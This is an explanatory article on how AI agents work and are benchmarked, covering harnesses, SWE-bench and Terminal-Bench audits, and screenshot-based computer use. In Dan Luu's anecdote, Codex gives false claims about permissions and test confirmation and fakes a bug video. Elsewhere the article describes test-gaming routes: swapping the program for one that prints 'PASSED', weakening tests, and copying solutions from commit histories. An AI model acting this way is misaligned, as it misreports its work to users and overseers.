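# AI agents that read screens, complete long tasks and write code: how their abilities have grown and how they compare with humans

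## What an AI agent is and how its progress is measured

An AI agent is a language model that works in a loop, taking an action with a tool, reading the result and choosing the next action. The programmer Simon Willison defines an agent as "something that runs tools in a loop to achieve a goal". On its own, a language model only turns text (and, in newer models, images) into more text. With tools and a loop, it can run programs, edit files and click buttons in a browser, and it can keep going until it finishes the job or reaches a limit. OpenAI's Codex and Anthropic's Claude Code are well-known agents for programming.

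Anthropic's *Building effective agents*, from December 2024, distinguishes agents from workflows, which also use language models. In a workflow, a programmer fixes the sequence of steps beforehand and the model carries out each one, whereas in an agent the model chooses the steps as it goes. This helps when nobody can predict how many steps a task will take, as is usually the case with fixing a bug. However, agents cost more to run, and an early mistake can spoil everything that comes after it.

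Claims about agents range from modest success rates to a hundredfold advantage over people in coding efficiency. Judging them requires some idea of how an agent's loop works and what the published numbers measure.

### The agent loop

Engineers call the software around the model the harness, or sometimes the scaffold. It gives the model its tools, returns the results and manages the model's memory. A tool is an operation the harness can carry out at the model's request, such as running a command or taking a screenshot.

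Bolin (2026) describes OpenAI's version of the cycle in *Unrolling the Codex agent loop*. The harness first builds a prompt containing standing instructions, a list of the tools, a note on permissions and the current folder, and then the user's request. The model receives the prompt as tokens, which are words or pieces of words coded as numbers, and produces more tokens in reply. The reply is either a message to the user or a request for a tool call. If it is a tool call, the harness runs it, adds the output to the end of the prompt and sends the whole prompt to the model again. One action and the observation that follows make one step. The loop ends when the model replies with a message and no tool call.

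The model doesn't operate the computer directly, and in Codex each request to the model is independent, so the text it receives must include everything it needs to know about the job. The context window is the maximum number of tokens that a model can take into account in one call, including both input and output, and a long job can fill it. If each step adds 1,000 tokens, the hundredth call sends 100,000 tokens, bringing the total for the run to about five million. Because this total grows with the square of the number of steps, Codex reuses computation from earlier calls wherever the beginning of the prompt has stayed the same. Once the prompt passes a set length, Codex also replaces it with a shorter version, a process called compaction.

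Small choices in the harness can matter a lot. When engineers at Anthropic built an agent to fix software bugs, the model kept making mistakes with relative file paths after it moved to another folder. They changed the tool to accept only full paths, and the mistakes stopped. The engineers said they spent more time on the tools than on the overall prompt.

### A web form that fails to submit

Suppose a small company's sign-up page has stopped working, and someone asks an agent to find out why nothing happens when visitors press Submit.

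The agent first runs a command that starts the program and its tests. The text output shows that one test failed, and the error message includes a file name, a line number and a field called "email" that the code cannot find. The agent opens the file and the page's source and sees that somebody renamed the field on the page but not in the code. It edits the line and runs the tests again, and they pass. A model that could not process images could have done all of this, because every step so far has needed only text.

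The form still doesn't work, though. The agent opens the page in a browser, fills in the fields, clicks Submit and takes a screenshot. The screenshot shows a cookie banner covering the button, so the click landed on the banner. No error message appears, because nothing in the program has failed. An agent can also read a page through its accessibility tree, a structured text list of the buttons, fields and labels, but that list might well include the Submit button with no sign that it is covered. The agent needs vision to see the banner. It also needs grounding, which means finding the exact place on the screen that "the Submit button" refers to.

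The agent edits the page's styling to move the banner, reloads, takes another screenshot, submits the form and checks the database for the new account. Then it runs the tests again in case the change to the banner broke something. This takes memory, because a dozen steps in, the context window must still contain the original request, the first error and both edits.

The harness builder partly decides how far back an agent can look. *OS-Omni* (Shen, Hsieh and colleagues, 2026) tested agents on 300 computer tasks across desktops, phones and the web, and by default gave them the current screenshot and the three most recent steps. Under that default, the agent with the broken form would no longer have the first error message in its input by the time it opened the browser.

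### How a benchmark scores an agent

A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks used to compare agents. Each task has a starting state, an instruction and a way of checking the result. Anthropic's *Demystifying evals for AI agents*, from January 2026, defines a trial as one attempt at a task and the outcome as the state of the environment when the trial ends. If an agent says it has booked a flight, for example, the check is whether the reservation is in the database.

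Shen and colleagues write this rule as R(τ) = g(s_T), where τ is the whole run, including all observations and actions, s_T is the machine's state when the run ends, and g is the check for that particular task. The score depends only on the final state, not on the steps the agent took or on whether the screen looks right. In the benchmark's simulated bank, one agent submitted the same transfer twice. In its travel app, another made five confirmed bookings but duplicated one and left one out. A binary score counts both runs as failures because it credits only fully completed tasks. A partial score would have given the second run some credit for its correct bookings.

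For code, the check is usually a set of tests that the agent can't see. The agent gets a software project and a written description of the change to make. Some tests fail before the change and must pass after it. Others already pass and must keep passing, which catches agents that fix one feature, such as the sign-up form, but break another, such as the login page.

This works only if the tests are good. Dan, Da and colleagues (2026), in *SWE-Bench Pro V2*, set the standard that tests should pass every solution that satisfies the instruction and fail all others. They audited the 731 public tasks of SWE-Bench Pro, a widely used coding benchmark, and repaired or discarded 480 of them. In one task, agents followed the instruction and reported an app's name as "Sample.app", but the hidden test required "Sample". The old set-up could also pass solutions that fixed nothing. It graded the work on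 the same machine the agent had just used, so a script that only replaced the Python program with one that prints "PASSED" got full marks. On the repaired set, the best system solves 99.4% of tasks. The old scores therefore counted some correct solutions as failures and some false ones as successes.

Automatic checks are also used to train agents. In reinforcement learning, a model attempts tasks many times, the check gives each attempt a reward (say 1 if the tests pass and 0 if they don't), and the training procedure adjusts the model's internal numbers to make the action sequences that earned reward more likely. Nobody has to write out the correct sequence. Dan and colleagues note that training environments for coding agents use the same format of a sealed-off machine plus tests. Code suits this method unusually well because tests take little time and computing power to run and an agent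 can use their results to try again, whereas good taste in page design is hard to check automatically. Agents therefore probably improve fastest at the kinds of work that a machine can grade, which are also the easiest to build benchmarks for. Flawed checks do harm in training too, because rewarding a model for passing a bad test makes it better at passing that test.

An agent's score is also compared with a human baseline, which is the measured success rate or working time of people given the same tasks. On OS-Omni, people succeeded 77.3% of the time, averaged over the platforms, against 68.5% for the best agent, Claude Opus 5.5. On the Linux tasks alone, Gemini 4 Argon outperformed people, 95.8% to 74.6%. But those people had only basic software skills and had never seen the tasks, so the result doesn't show that the agent would outperform someone who uses Linux every day.

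METR, a research organisation that evaluates AI systems, mostly uses the time people take to complete a task as its human baseline. According to METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, it pays professionals with about five years of relevant experience on average to do its tasks as fast as they can. It then takes the geometric mean of the successful times, which a few very slow people distort less than they would an ordinary average. These professionals start without prior context, like a new hire, and METR notes that someone who already knew the project would probably be quicker.

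### The harness, the budget and the number of attempts

The same model can get quite different scores in different harnesses. *Stop Comparing LLM Agents Without Disclosing the Harness* (2026) gives the case of Claude Opus 4.5, which scored 45.9% on SWE-bench Pro in a standardised harness and 55.4% in Claude Code. *The Scaffold Effect in Coding Agents* (2026) cites scores of 52.1% and 57.8% for the same model in two harnesses on Terminal-Bench 2.0, a set of command-line tasks. The lower-scoring harness used 256.9 million input tokens, and the higher-scoring one used 3.9 million.

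Some of the difference in scores between harnesses may be chance. *What Does a Harness Buy?* (Liu and Han, 2026) compared switching harnesses with rerunning the same model in the same harness, a check that most earlier work had left out. On 45 hard coding tasks, switching harness changed the result of 13% of tasks at the median, and so did rerunning. None of the three harnesses led consistently across seven models. One of them, OpenCode, trailed by 8 to 9 points with one model but led another harness by 14 points with a different model. *SciWorkBench* (2026), a benchmark of scientific work, also found that the better harness depended on the model. Liu and Han also cite ten repeats of one unchanged set-up whose scores differed by up to 6 points, so a gap of 5.7 points between two single runs could be luck. The gap of 9.5 points for Claude Opus 4.5 is harder to attribute to luck. Changing the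 model tends to make a bigger difference than changing the harness. *From Question Answering to Task Completion* (2026), a survey of harness design, shows one simple harness scoring 52.8% with Claude 3.7 Sonnet and 76.8% with Claude Opus 4.5.

Budgets also affect scores, because every test caps the tokens, steps or time an agent may use, and an agent that hits the cap usually fails. OS-Omni stops runs on a single device at 300 steps. OpenCode's 8-to-9-point deficit coincided with replies that were cut off at a length limit, which that harness does not continue. The model may have been approaching the task correctly when it reached the limit. METR checks after its runs whether the model had enough tokens.

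Then there is the number of tries. Anthropic describes two measures: pass@k, the chance that at least one of k attempts succeeds, and pass^k, the chance that all of them do. For a single task with success chance p and independent attempts,

pass@k = 1 − (1 − p)^k and pass^k = p^k.

If an agent has a 75% chance of success on each independent attempt (p = 0.75), it has a 98% chance of succeeding at least once in three attempts and a 42% chance of succeeding all three times. The 98% is relevant to someone who can easily pick out a good solution from the three, while the 42% is relevant to a customer who needs the agent to work every time.

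The formulas give wrong answers if p is an average over many tasks. On tasks that take an expert between 90 minutes and three hours, METR found that GPT-5 always succeeded on about a third, always failed on another third and was inconsistent on the rest. Its average success rate was therefore very roughly one half. If each try had a 50% chance of success, at least one of six independent tries would succeed 98% of the time. But METR's six runs per task could have solved only about two thirds of these tasks, because GPT-5 always failed on the others.

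### Four quantities that people confuse

The success rate is the share of attempted tasks that an agent completes. It depends on how hard the tasks are, so an agent can have a high success rate and a short time horizon. For example, an agent that completes 95% of tasks that take a person five minutes may fail at nearly all tasks that take an afternoon.

An agent's time horizon is the length of task, measured by how long it takes skilled humans, at which a curve fitted to the agent's results predicts a given success rate, usually 50% or 80%. Agents can have a long horizon in one kind of work and a low success rate in another. GPT-5, which METR added to its chart in August 2025, had a 50% horizon of about 2 hours 17 minutes on tasks that mostly involve software. Claude Opus 5.5, which is more than a year newer, has the best success rate on OS-Omni's iPhone tasks, at 41.7%. Tasks in that benchmark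 take people 200 seconds on average.

Run duration is how long an agent works, in clock time, without a person stepping in. METR warns against reading its time horizons as run durations. Agents are typically several times faster than people on the tasks they complete, so a task that takes a person two hours may take an agent well under an hour. A long run can also achieve nothing, as when an agent spends eight hours retrying the same broken command.

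Throughput is the amount of code, or the number of code changes, that agents produce per unit of time. A thousand agents that each fix a one-hour bug have a huge throughput, but can still have a time horizon of one hour. METR similarly counts a thousand one-hour maths problems as a one-hour task done a thousand times.

A figure from OpenAI shows how easily these measures can be confused. By mid-August 2026 its researchers were running 3.1 "agent-workdays" for every human workday. eWeek's *OpenAI’s AI Research Intern Is Here* points out that this figure adds up the running time of all the agents, many of them working in parallel, and doesn't measure what they got done. It therefore doesn't show that each researcher gained the equivalent of three colleagues. An agent that watches a training run overnight adds many hours to the total but may write no code. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026)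 reports success separately. In October agents completed an estimated 46% of the research tasks that would take a person two to four hours, and the rate varied from 79% for monitoring training runs to 25% for writing code for the systems that run finished models.

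## Reading error messages and repairing code

An agent receives an error message as text, like the output of any other command. Much of its skill at repairing code depends on how it uses that text.

### A traceback, line by line

When an error stops a Python program, Python prints a traceback, which lists the function calls that were in progress at that moment. Suppose a shop has a small program, report.py, that works out the average value of a month's orders. Somebody runs it for September 2026 and gets this:

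```
Traceback (most recent call last):
  File "report.py", line 8, in <module>
    print(average_order("2026-09"))
  File "report.py", line 6, in average_order
    return total / len(orders)
ZeroDivisionError: division by zero
```

The error message is easiest to read from the bottom. The last line gives the type of exception (Python's term for an error of this kind) and a short description. The two lines above it show that the program stopped at line 6 of report.py, inside the function average_order, which divides the total by the number of orders. The two lines above those show the call that led to the crash, in which line 8 called average_order for September.

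Before opening any file, an agent can tell from this that the list of orders was empty, because line 6 divides by its length, len(orders). It can only guess why, and the obvious guess is that the shop sold nothing in September. The agent opens the order file and finds that the shop was closed all month. It edits the function to return "no orders" when the list is empty, then reruns the program, which now prints "no orders". It also runs the report for August to check that a normal month still gives the same average as before.

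### When the fault is somewhere else

If the shop had been open in September and taken 412 orders, Python would print the same traceback, but the same edit would be a mistake. The program would stop crashing but would wrongly report to the owner that nobody had bought anything.

The fault this time is in a second file, load.py. Line 4 of report.py calls a function in that file that reads all the orders and keeps those from the requested month. Somebody recently changed the function to write dates as 14/09/2026 instead of 2026-09-14, but it still keeps only orders whose date begins with "2026-09", so it now keeps none. The traceback doesn't include load.py because it lists only unfinished calls, and the function had already returned an empty list without any error.

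So the agent has to work backwards from the crash to the source of the wrong value. It can search the project for the code that fills the list of orders, which leads to load.py. It can also add logging, which means extra lines that print intermediate values. If the program reads 412 orders and keeps 0, the fault must lie between those two points. Before attempting a fix, the agent should write a test that reproduces the fault, such as a file with one September order and a check that the function returns one order. If the test fails on the broken program and passes after the edit, the agent has some evidence that it repaired the fault and didn't just hide the crash.

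If the report worked last month and nobody knows what changed, the agent can use bisection. Programmers save each change to a project as a commit, so the agent can go back to the version halfway between a good one and a bad one, test it, discard the half of the history that can't contain the fault, and repeat. Finding one bad commit among n takes about log₂ n tests, or about ten for a thousand commits. Git, the program most projects use to store their history, has a command for this. However, bisection needs a test that gives the right result every time. A single wrong result makes the agent discard the half that contains the fault, and the search then ends at a commit that didn't cause it.

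### The video of a bug

In *Agentic test processes, LLM benchmarks, and other notes on agentic coding*, the software engineer Dan Luu describes a search of this kind that went wrong. In 2025 he asked Codex to find the commit that had introduced a user interface bug. The code had no tests, so Git's bisection command was no use, and he gave Codex a range of dates to search instead. Codex first chose a commit outside the range, then one or two that were obviously wrong, and then one that looked plausible. When Luu asked it to prove or disprove its theory, it replied that it had written a test and confirmed the commit.

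Luu asked for a video of the bug in the full development environment. Codex falsely replied that it didn't have permission to do that and offered a video made with Playwright, a browser automation tool. The video showed the feature working before the commit and failing after it. Luu found it convincing but still suspected something was wrong, so he tried both versions by hand. The bug did not appear as the video had shown. Codex had built an artificial browser environment that produced the failure without involving the real program.

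The next commit Codex chose was the right one, and Luu still thinks the agent saved him a lot of time. This is one anecdote about a model that is now old, so it can't show how often agents make this mistake. But any agent that writes the test, the environment and the fix can produce a failure and a repair unrelated to the user's bug. Luu caught the problem because he ran the real program himself, using versions from before and after the commit.

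### Why feedback helps, and how it misleads

A model that writes a program in one go has to get every name, data type and file path right without seeing the program run. An agent that runs its code can correct its mistakes, using error messages to find roughly where to look and tests to help decide when to stop.

How much the tests help depends on how many wrong fixes they let through. Suppose that each attempt at a fix is correct with probability p, that correct fixes always pass the tests, and that wrong ones pass with probability f. Each attempt then has a chance p of passing rightly and a chance (1 − p)f of passing wrongly. If attempts are independent and the agent stops at the first pass, the fix it hands in is correct with probability

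p / (p + (1 − p)f).

If p = 0.3, a single unchecked attempt is right 30% of the time. With perfect tests (f = 0), every fix the agent hands in is right, provided its budget lasts until it finds one. The share of correct fixes falls to 81% if the tests let through one wrong fix in ten, and to 46% if they let through half, which is still better than one unchecked attempt but too low to rely on. Real attempts aren't independent, because a good error message makes the second attempt better than the first, while an agent that has misunderstood the problem may repeat its mistake every time.

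Some faults produce no error message. The paper on Terminal-Bench, a command-line benchmark, describes an agent that had to fit two known peaks in a Raman spectrum, a measurement of light intensity used to study materials. The file gave wavelengths in nanometres, but the agent looked for the peaks at their positions in wavenumbers, the more usual unit. The program ran and the fit succeeded, but the results were meaningless. The agent said it would sanity-check them, yet it missed negative amplitudes and implausibly wide peaks. Faults in a page's appearance, such as the cookie banner over the Submit button, often don't show up in the text output either.

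An agent can also get rid of an error without repairing anything. The "no orders" edit did this by accident in the second version of the shop's problem. An agent told to make the tests pass could do the same by catching and ignoring the exception, or by weakening the test.

One way to limit this is to have something other than the agent decide whether the work is done. *LongHorizon-Harness* (Ma, Huang and colleagues, 2026) divides the job between a manager that picks the next subtask, an executor that carries it out and an auditor that can inspect the results but can't change them. The manager marks a subtask as complete only if the auditor has confirmed it, whatever the executor reports. Using Qwen 3.7-Plus, this arrangement scored 77.2% on Terminal-Bench 2.1, while Claude Code on its own scored 69.7% with the same model. Both set-ups let the model run code and read the errors, so the gain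 comes from something beyond that feedback. But the auditor may not account for all of it, because the executor also starts each subtask with a fresh context window.

Luu prefers better tests. He spent the first decade of his career at Centaur, a hardware company where about a thousand machines generated and ran random tests around the clock and people wrote almost none by hand. He reports that several people who tried something similar with agents found bugs immediately, including bugs that the agents had missed when told only to look for bugs or to "test more". This is anecdotal too, but it makes sense. In the shop's case, a program that fed the loader orders with random dates and counted what came back would have exposed the fault even if nobody had suspected the date format.

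### SWE-bench and its hidden tests

SWE-bench, released in 2023, is the best-known test of whether models can repair real software. Its tasks come from 12 open-source Python projects on GitHub, a site where programmers store and discuss code. Each task is based on an issue (a bug report or request posted there) and the pull request that resolved it (a proposed change that the project's programmers reviewed and accepted).

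The model gets the text of the issue and the project as it stood before the fix, and it has to produce a patch (a set of changes to the code). The evaluator applies the patch and runs two sets of tests that the model hasn't seen, which the research organisation Epoch AI calls Fail-to-Pass and Pass-to-Pass. If the shop's program were a SWE-bench task, a Fail-to-Pass test might load the September orders and check that the result is 412, and a Pass-to-Pass test might check that the program still adds up prices correctly. The "no orders" edit would fail the first test. The task counts as solved only if every test in both sets passes.

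In October 2023 the best model on SWE-bench, Claude 2, solved 1.96% of the tasks. Some tasks were unfair, with vague descriptions or tests that rejected correct fixes, so OpenAI had software engineers review 1,699 of them, with three engineers on each task. In August 2024 it released 500 that passed the review as SWE-bench Verified. GPT-4o solved 33.2% of those, though this score isn't strictly comparable with Claude 2's because the set had been cleaned up. By February 2026 the best score on Verified was 80.9%. In June, Vals AI's *Claude Fable 5* (2026) reported a score of 95.0% from the testing company's own run.

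The 95% score may not mean that agents can repair nearly any reported bug in a well-kept Python project. A passing patch may still not be good enough for the people who run the project, as the title of METR's *Many SWE-bench-Passing PRs Would Not Be Merged into Main* (2026) indicates. OpenAI had already abandoned the benchmark by the time of the Vals AI run.

### What the audits found

OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) describes an audit of 138 problems that its o3 model had not consistently solved in 64 runs. At least six experienced engineers reviewed each problem. They found serious flaws in the tests or description of 59.4% of the problems.

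The most common flaw, in 35.5% of the audited problems, was a test that required details the problem hadn't asked for. In one problem, a diagram-drawing tool in the Python project pylint had to take account of type hints, notes in the code about what kind of data a variable holds. The programmer who originally fixed it happened to write a new function called get_annotation, and the hidden tests import that function by name, so a patch that solves the problem another way crashes them with "ImportError: cannot import name 'get_annotation'". This time the fault is where the traceback points, at line 32 of the test file, but the agent never sees the traceback.

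In another 18.8%, the tests checked for things that the description left out. For example, one fix to the mathematics library SymPy resolved three issues, but the task described only one of them while the tests covered all three.

The 59.4% applies only to the problems OpenAI chose because a strong model kept failing them, which is where one would expect to find the broken ones. That is about 82 problems, or 16% of the benchmark's 500. If an agent that hadn't seen the answers could solve none of these, it could score at most about 84%. A model that scores 95% fails only 25 of the 500, so it must have passed at least 57 of the 82. Some of those may have been very hard rather than broken, the model may have guessed a function's name from the project's naming conventions, or it may have remembered the answers.

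There is good evidence that models have memorized some answers. The projects and their fixes are public, and AI companies train models on public code. One task in Django, a tool for building websites, required a parameter, edit_only, that the description didn't specify. GPT-5.2's reasoning included a correct guess that the parameter was added around version 4.1. OpenAI then used GPT-5 to test what three models from different companies could recall about the tasks. All three could reproduce details of some fixes. Gemini 3 Flash produced a task's description and fix, including the line numbers, from only the task's identification number.

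None of this shows how many points of a given score come from memory. OpenAI still thinks the benchmark was a strong signal of progress after its release, but objects to using it on the newest models. Epoch AI once described the error rate as relatively low, but now labels its *SWE-bench Verified* page "Flawed".

OpenAI recommended that developers switch to SWE-bench Pro, a harder set of tasks built by the data company Scale AI. According to the Center for AI Safety's *Evaluating AI Progress on SWE-Bench Pro*, the set's 731 public tasks cover four programming languages. The best score on them rose from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months. OpenAI then withdrew its recommendation in July 2026.

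OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* explains why. An automatic filter picked out 286 suspicious tasks. Agents based on Codex investigated them by running the tests and reading the code, and a researcher then made the final judgment, marking 200 as broken. Five engineers also reviewed each suspicious task, and their review marked 249 as broken. OpenAI estimated that about 30% of the benchmark is broken. The two reviews disagreed most about tests that check too little and let incomplete fixes through. The engineers put 9.4% of the benchmark in that category, and the agents put 4.1% there.

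Simply adding or subtracting the broken tasks would not correct the 80.3%, because strict tests push scores down and lax ones push them up. The Decoder's *OpenAI finds roughly 30 percent of popular AI coding test is broken* reports that Artificial Analysis, a company that tests AI models, had already dropped the benchmark because some models copied solutions from the projects' commit histories. Agents also search these histories legitimately when they bisect.

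The LessWrong post *SWE-bench Pro is even worse* includes a separate audit's estimate that 15–24% of the tasks are unsolvable, which is lower than OpenAI's figure. The estimates may differ partly because the separate audit counted tasks with ambiguous descriptions or overly narrow tests, whereas OpenAI also counted tests that let incomplete fixes through.

### Terminal-Bench

Terminal-Bench covers a wider range of command-line work than bug repair, including setting up systems, processing data and training models. *Terminal-Bench* (2026) describes version 2.0, which has 89 tasks inspired by real workflows. Buchanan, Linderman and Re, in *Benchmarks as Software*, found defects in 28 of these tasks. Fixing them raised scores by up to 12 percentage points but hardly changed the ranking of 19 agents (a rank correlation of 0.958, where 1 means an identical order). At least in this case, the flawed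 benchmark was more reliable for comparing agents than for measuring how good they were.

Terminal-Bench's maintainers now revise it continually and number the versions like software, which makes the history of its scores rather confusing. According to Merrill and Shaw (2025), Claude 4 Opus had the best reported score on the first version in May 2025, at 43.2%. By the summer of 2026, Claude Fable 5 had scored 83.8% on version 2.1, but the same model scored 33.8% on version 3.0, which has harder tasks. Version 3.0 also moved the checking to a separate container, a sealed-off environment that the agent can't tamper with.

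Version 4.0 followed in August with 66 tasks. The maintainers had removed eight tasks, fixed around twenty and given agents a flat limit of eight hours per task. Fable 5 now scored 44.5%, almost 11 points higher than before, although the model hadn't changed. Scores from different versions of the benchmark therefore can't be combined into a single curve.

Scores within one version are more informative. *Terminal-Bench 4.0*, by Snorkel AI, which supports the benchmark, lists four Anthropic models that all ran in Claude Code on the same 66 tasks. Claude Opus 4.8, released in May 2026, solved 23.6%. Fable 5, from June, solved 44.5%, Opus 5 from July 53.9% and Opus 5.5 from September 64.8%. A change of harness or tasks can't explain this rise of 41 points in under four months. Memorization might explain a little of it, since the tasks are public, and the maintainers removed two from version 4.0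 because solutions had appeared online. Terminal-Bench also acknowledges grants for its leaderboard runs from OpenAI, Anthropic, Z.ai and SpaceX AI, which all have models on the leaderboard and therefore a stake in the results.

The newest results come from Artificial Analysis' *Terminal-Bench 4.0 Benchmark*, and the company ran the tests itself. As of late November 2026, Kimi K3.1 Pro led with 67.2%, followed by Gemini 4 Carbon with 65.2% and GPT-6.2 Astra with 64.1%. The gap between first and third place is about two of the 66 tasks. Snorkel AI gives margins of roughly three points either way for most models on its own list, so the order of these three could easily change in a rerun.

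## Reading screenshots and operating a graphical interface

A command-line agent reads and writes text, but an agent usually works from screenshots when it operates software with a graphical interface, such as a spreadsheet, phone app or video editor. After each action, the harness takes a picture of the screen and sends it to the model, which replies with the next click or keystroke.

### How a screenshot becomes tokens

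The software that prepares a screenshot for the model cuts it into small squares called patches. An encoder then turns each patch into a list of numbers, which the model processes alongside the tokens of the text. For Anthropic's Claude models, a patch measures 28 by 28 pixels and counts as one token, so an image w pixels wide and h pixels high costs

⌈w / 28⌉ × ⌈h / 28⌉ tokens.

The brackets mean rounding up, because the software pads the right and bottom edges until the image divides evenly into patches. A common desktop screen is 1,920 by 1,080 pixels. Dividing by 28 gives 68.6 and 38.6, which round up to 69 and 39, so the screenshot uses 69 × 39 = 2,691 tokens. A hundred such screenshots would use about 269,000 tokens, which is one reason for a harness to send only the last few.

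That count assumes the screenshot goes in at full size, but Anthropic shrinks any image above a set limit. Standard models accept at most 1,568 pixels on the longer side and 1,568 tokens in total. The largest copy of this screenshot that fits is about 1,456 by 819 pixels, which reduces 12-pixel letters to nine pixels tall. Anthropic's high-resolution models allow 2,576 pixels and 4,784 tokens, which is enough for this screen but not for a 4K one (3,840 by 2,160 pixels). A 4K screenshot would shrink by a third in each dimension on those models and by more than 60% on standard ones, where 12-pixel letters would end up less than five pixels tall.

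Shrinking an image blends neighbouring pixels. At five pixels tall, the letters "rn" can look like "m", and a decimal point may disappear. The model then has to infer the text from context, which might work for a menu label but not for the total on an invoice, and a mistake produces no error message. An agent can avoid this by zooming in or cropping, because an image of a small region fits within the size limit without being shrunk.

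OpenAI's models also use patches, and the developer can choose how much detail to keep. OpenAI's *Image input token and cost calculator* gives the example of a 6,000-by-6,000-pixel image. At the "original" setting, it needs 35,344 patches, more than GPT-5.6's limit of 30,000. The "high" setting shrinks it to 2,500 patches, but OpenAI advises against that setting for tasks that need precise image coordinates. Token counts aren't comparable between OpenAI and Anthropic. A 1,024-by-1,024-pixel image uses 1,229 tokens in OpenAI's example, which includes a multiplier of 1.2, and 1,369 by Anthropic's formula.

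### Finding the place to click

Once the model has decided to press a button, it has to give the harness a location, which is the grounding step. *OSWorld* (Xie, Zhang and colleagues, 2024), a benchmark of desktop tasks, had models write commands such as click(300, 540), which means 300 pixels from the left edge of the screen and 540 from the top. The model produces these numbers in the same way as any other text. Grounding can fail even if the model has read the screen correctly and chosen the right button. A small icon may be only 16 pixels wide, less than one patch.

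The harness can also spoil a correct answer. Suppose it has shrunk a 1,920-by-1,080 screen to 1,456 by 819 pixels, and the model finds the Submit button at (728, 800) in the smaller picture. The harness has to multiply both coordinates by 1.319, giving (960, 1,055), before it moves the mouse. If it doesn't, the click lands far above and to the left of the button. Anthropic warns developers about a subtler mistake, which is to calculate the vertical scale from the padded image's height of 840 pixels instead of 819. The harness then clicks at a vertical coordinate of 1,029, which is 26 pixels too high and may well miss the button.

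Some benchmarks test only grounding. The model gets a screenshot and an instruction, and has to pick a point inside the rectangle that marks the right element. *ScreenSpot-Pro* (2025) does this with high-resolution screenshots of professional software, including tools for engineering design, video production and data analysis. These programs are hard because they fill large screens with tiny icons. The benchmark covers 23 applications across three operating systems, according to *Test-Time Reinforcement Learning for GUI Grounding via Region Consistency* (2025).

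*GUI-Spotlight* (2025) trains a model to narrow its focus to the relevant part of a screenshot over several rounds. A general-purpose model with about seven billion parameters (the internal numbers that training adjusts) scored 26.8% on ScreenSpot-Pro before this training, which raised its score by 11.9 points. A model of similar size that already specialised in interfaces reached 52.8% in October 2025 after training with this method on only 18,500 examples. These small 2025 models don't show how well the largest models of late 2026 can find an icon, but the gain suggests that some of the difficulty comes from looking at too much of the screen at once.

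Programmers also need to understand images, because bug reports about charts or maps often include screenshots. *SWE-bench Multimodal* (2024) collected 619 repair tasks with visual elements from 17 JavaScript projects. When the benchmark launched in October 2024, the best system solved 12.2% of them, while GPT-4o had already solved a third of SWE-bench Verified that summer. The images probably explain only part of the gap, because developers had built the coding agents of the time around SWE-bench's Python projects, and the multimodal tasks were also more complex. The 12.2% score is now two years old and mainly of historical interest.

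### Accessibility trees, numbered marks and program state

Besides looking at pixels, an agent can read the accessibility tree that an operating system builds for screen readers and other assistive software. Each entry gives an element's type, text, position and state, such as whether it is ticked or disabled. The agent can refer to an entry by its identifier instead of estimating coordinates, and it gets the exact text however small the letters are on the screen. However, some programs supply no tree or an incomplete one, and a tree may describe little of what is in a drawing or a 3D scene.

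Another technique, Set-of-Mark, keeps the screenshot but draws numbered labels over its buttons and fields. The model answers with a number, so grounding becomes a multiple-choice question. If an agent succeeds with the labels and fails without them, it presumably can choose the right action but can't locate the target on the screen. But the labels clutter the picture, and a model may choose an irrelevant one. Xie and colleagues found that accessibility trees and marks helped some models and misled others.

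An agent can also bypass the interface and read the program's state, meaning the files, databases and page structure behind the screen. If cell B7 of a spreadsheet shows 1,240, for example, it may contain the formula =SUM(B2:B6) or a number somebody typed. *StateAct* (Yang, Jian and colleagues, 2026) writes a screenshot as o = f(s), where s is the program's state and f is the process that draws it on the screen. If two states produce the same picture, so that f(s₁) = f(s₂), no model can tell from that picture which state produced it, however good its vision. An agent working from the screen would have to click on the cell to display the formula, whereas a few lines of Python can read it from the file.

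Some tasks require an agent to see the screen. For example, it has to see a chart to stop the labels from overlapping. It also needs to see the screen when an application stores its data where the agent can't find it, or when a dialog box responds only to a mouse.

### From OSWorld to OSWorld 2.0

OSWorld tested these abilities together in 369 tasks on a working Linux desktop, with ordinary programs such as a browser, a mail program and an image editor. Custom scripts checked the results, and agents could take up to 15 steps per task. In April 2024 the best model completed 12.24% of the tasks, while people completed 72.36%. On tasks that involved several applications, the best model completed 6.57%. Models often picked the wrong coordinates, repeated the same action or got stuck when an unexpected window appeared.

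*OSWorld 2.0* (2026) reports that by June 2026 Claude Opus 4.8 had scored 83.5% on OSWorld-Verified, a revised version of the benchmark. The score depends on the set-up, and Yang and colleagues got 77.3% in their own reference run with the same model. Both scores are above the human baseline for the original benchmark, but the comparison is inexact because the benchmark has been revised. The tasks also take people only about two minutes each, and most involve only one or two applications.

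OSWorld 2.0 has 108 tasks that take a skilled person a median of about 1.6 hours. In one, an expense claim, the agent has to read a guide to the claims portal, find receipts in an inbox, match them to bank charges and look up the employee's details in an old report. While it works, a new email arrives that changes what it should do. The documents also contain an inconsistency that the agent can resolve only by asking the user (a language model plays this part). Claude Opus 4.8 completed 20.6% of the benchmark's tasks, with a partial score of 54.8%.

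The scoring explains part of the fall from 83.5%. Each task has an average of 27 checkpoints, which cover details of the final files and records, and an agent must pass all of them to get the binary score. If an agent had an independent 95% chance of passing each of 27 checkpoints, it would pass them all only about 25% of the time (0.95²⁷ ≈ 0.25), while its partial score would average 95%.

But Opus 4.8 earned about 43% of the marks, on average, on the tasks it didn't complete, so most of these failures weren't near misses. The 20.6% of tasks it completed contribute 20.6 points to its partial score, and the other 79.4% contribute the remaining 34.2 points.

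OpenAI's figure of 72.6% for GPT-6 Astra on OSWorld 2.0 is also a partial score, and it covers the benchmark's offline set. The closer comparison is with Opus 4.8's 54.8%, though it is a loose one because the sets of tasks differ. Comparing Astra's score with the 20.6% instead would make it look more than three times as good as Opus 4.8.

Inability to click or write code caused only a minority of failures on OSWorld 2.0. In a purchasing task, a chat message changed the rules while the agent was working, and a later message changed the budget and the permitted vendors, but agents tended to keep following the old rules. Others forgot a required file format, guessed a missing fact when they could have asked the user, or submitted a form without checking it. The analysed agents spent less than 7% of their activity on recovering from and repairing mistakes.

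Some failures happen because the agent sees only a still screenshot between actions. On a travel site, an advertisement with a close button drifted across the page. The agent found the button correctly in the screenshot, but the advertisement had moved by the time the agent decided to click. Locating the button more accurately in the screenshot wouldn't have helped. A person follows the movement and clicks without much thought.

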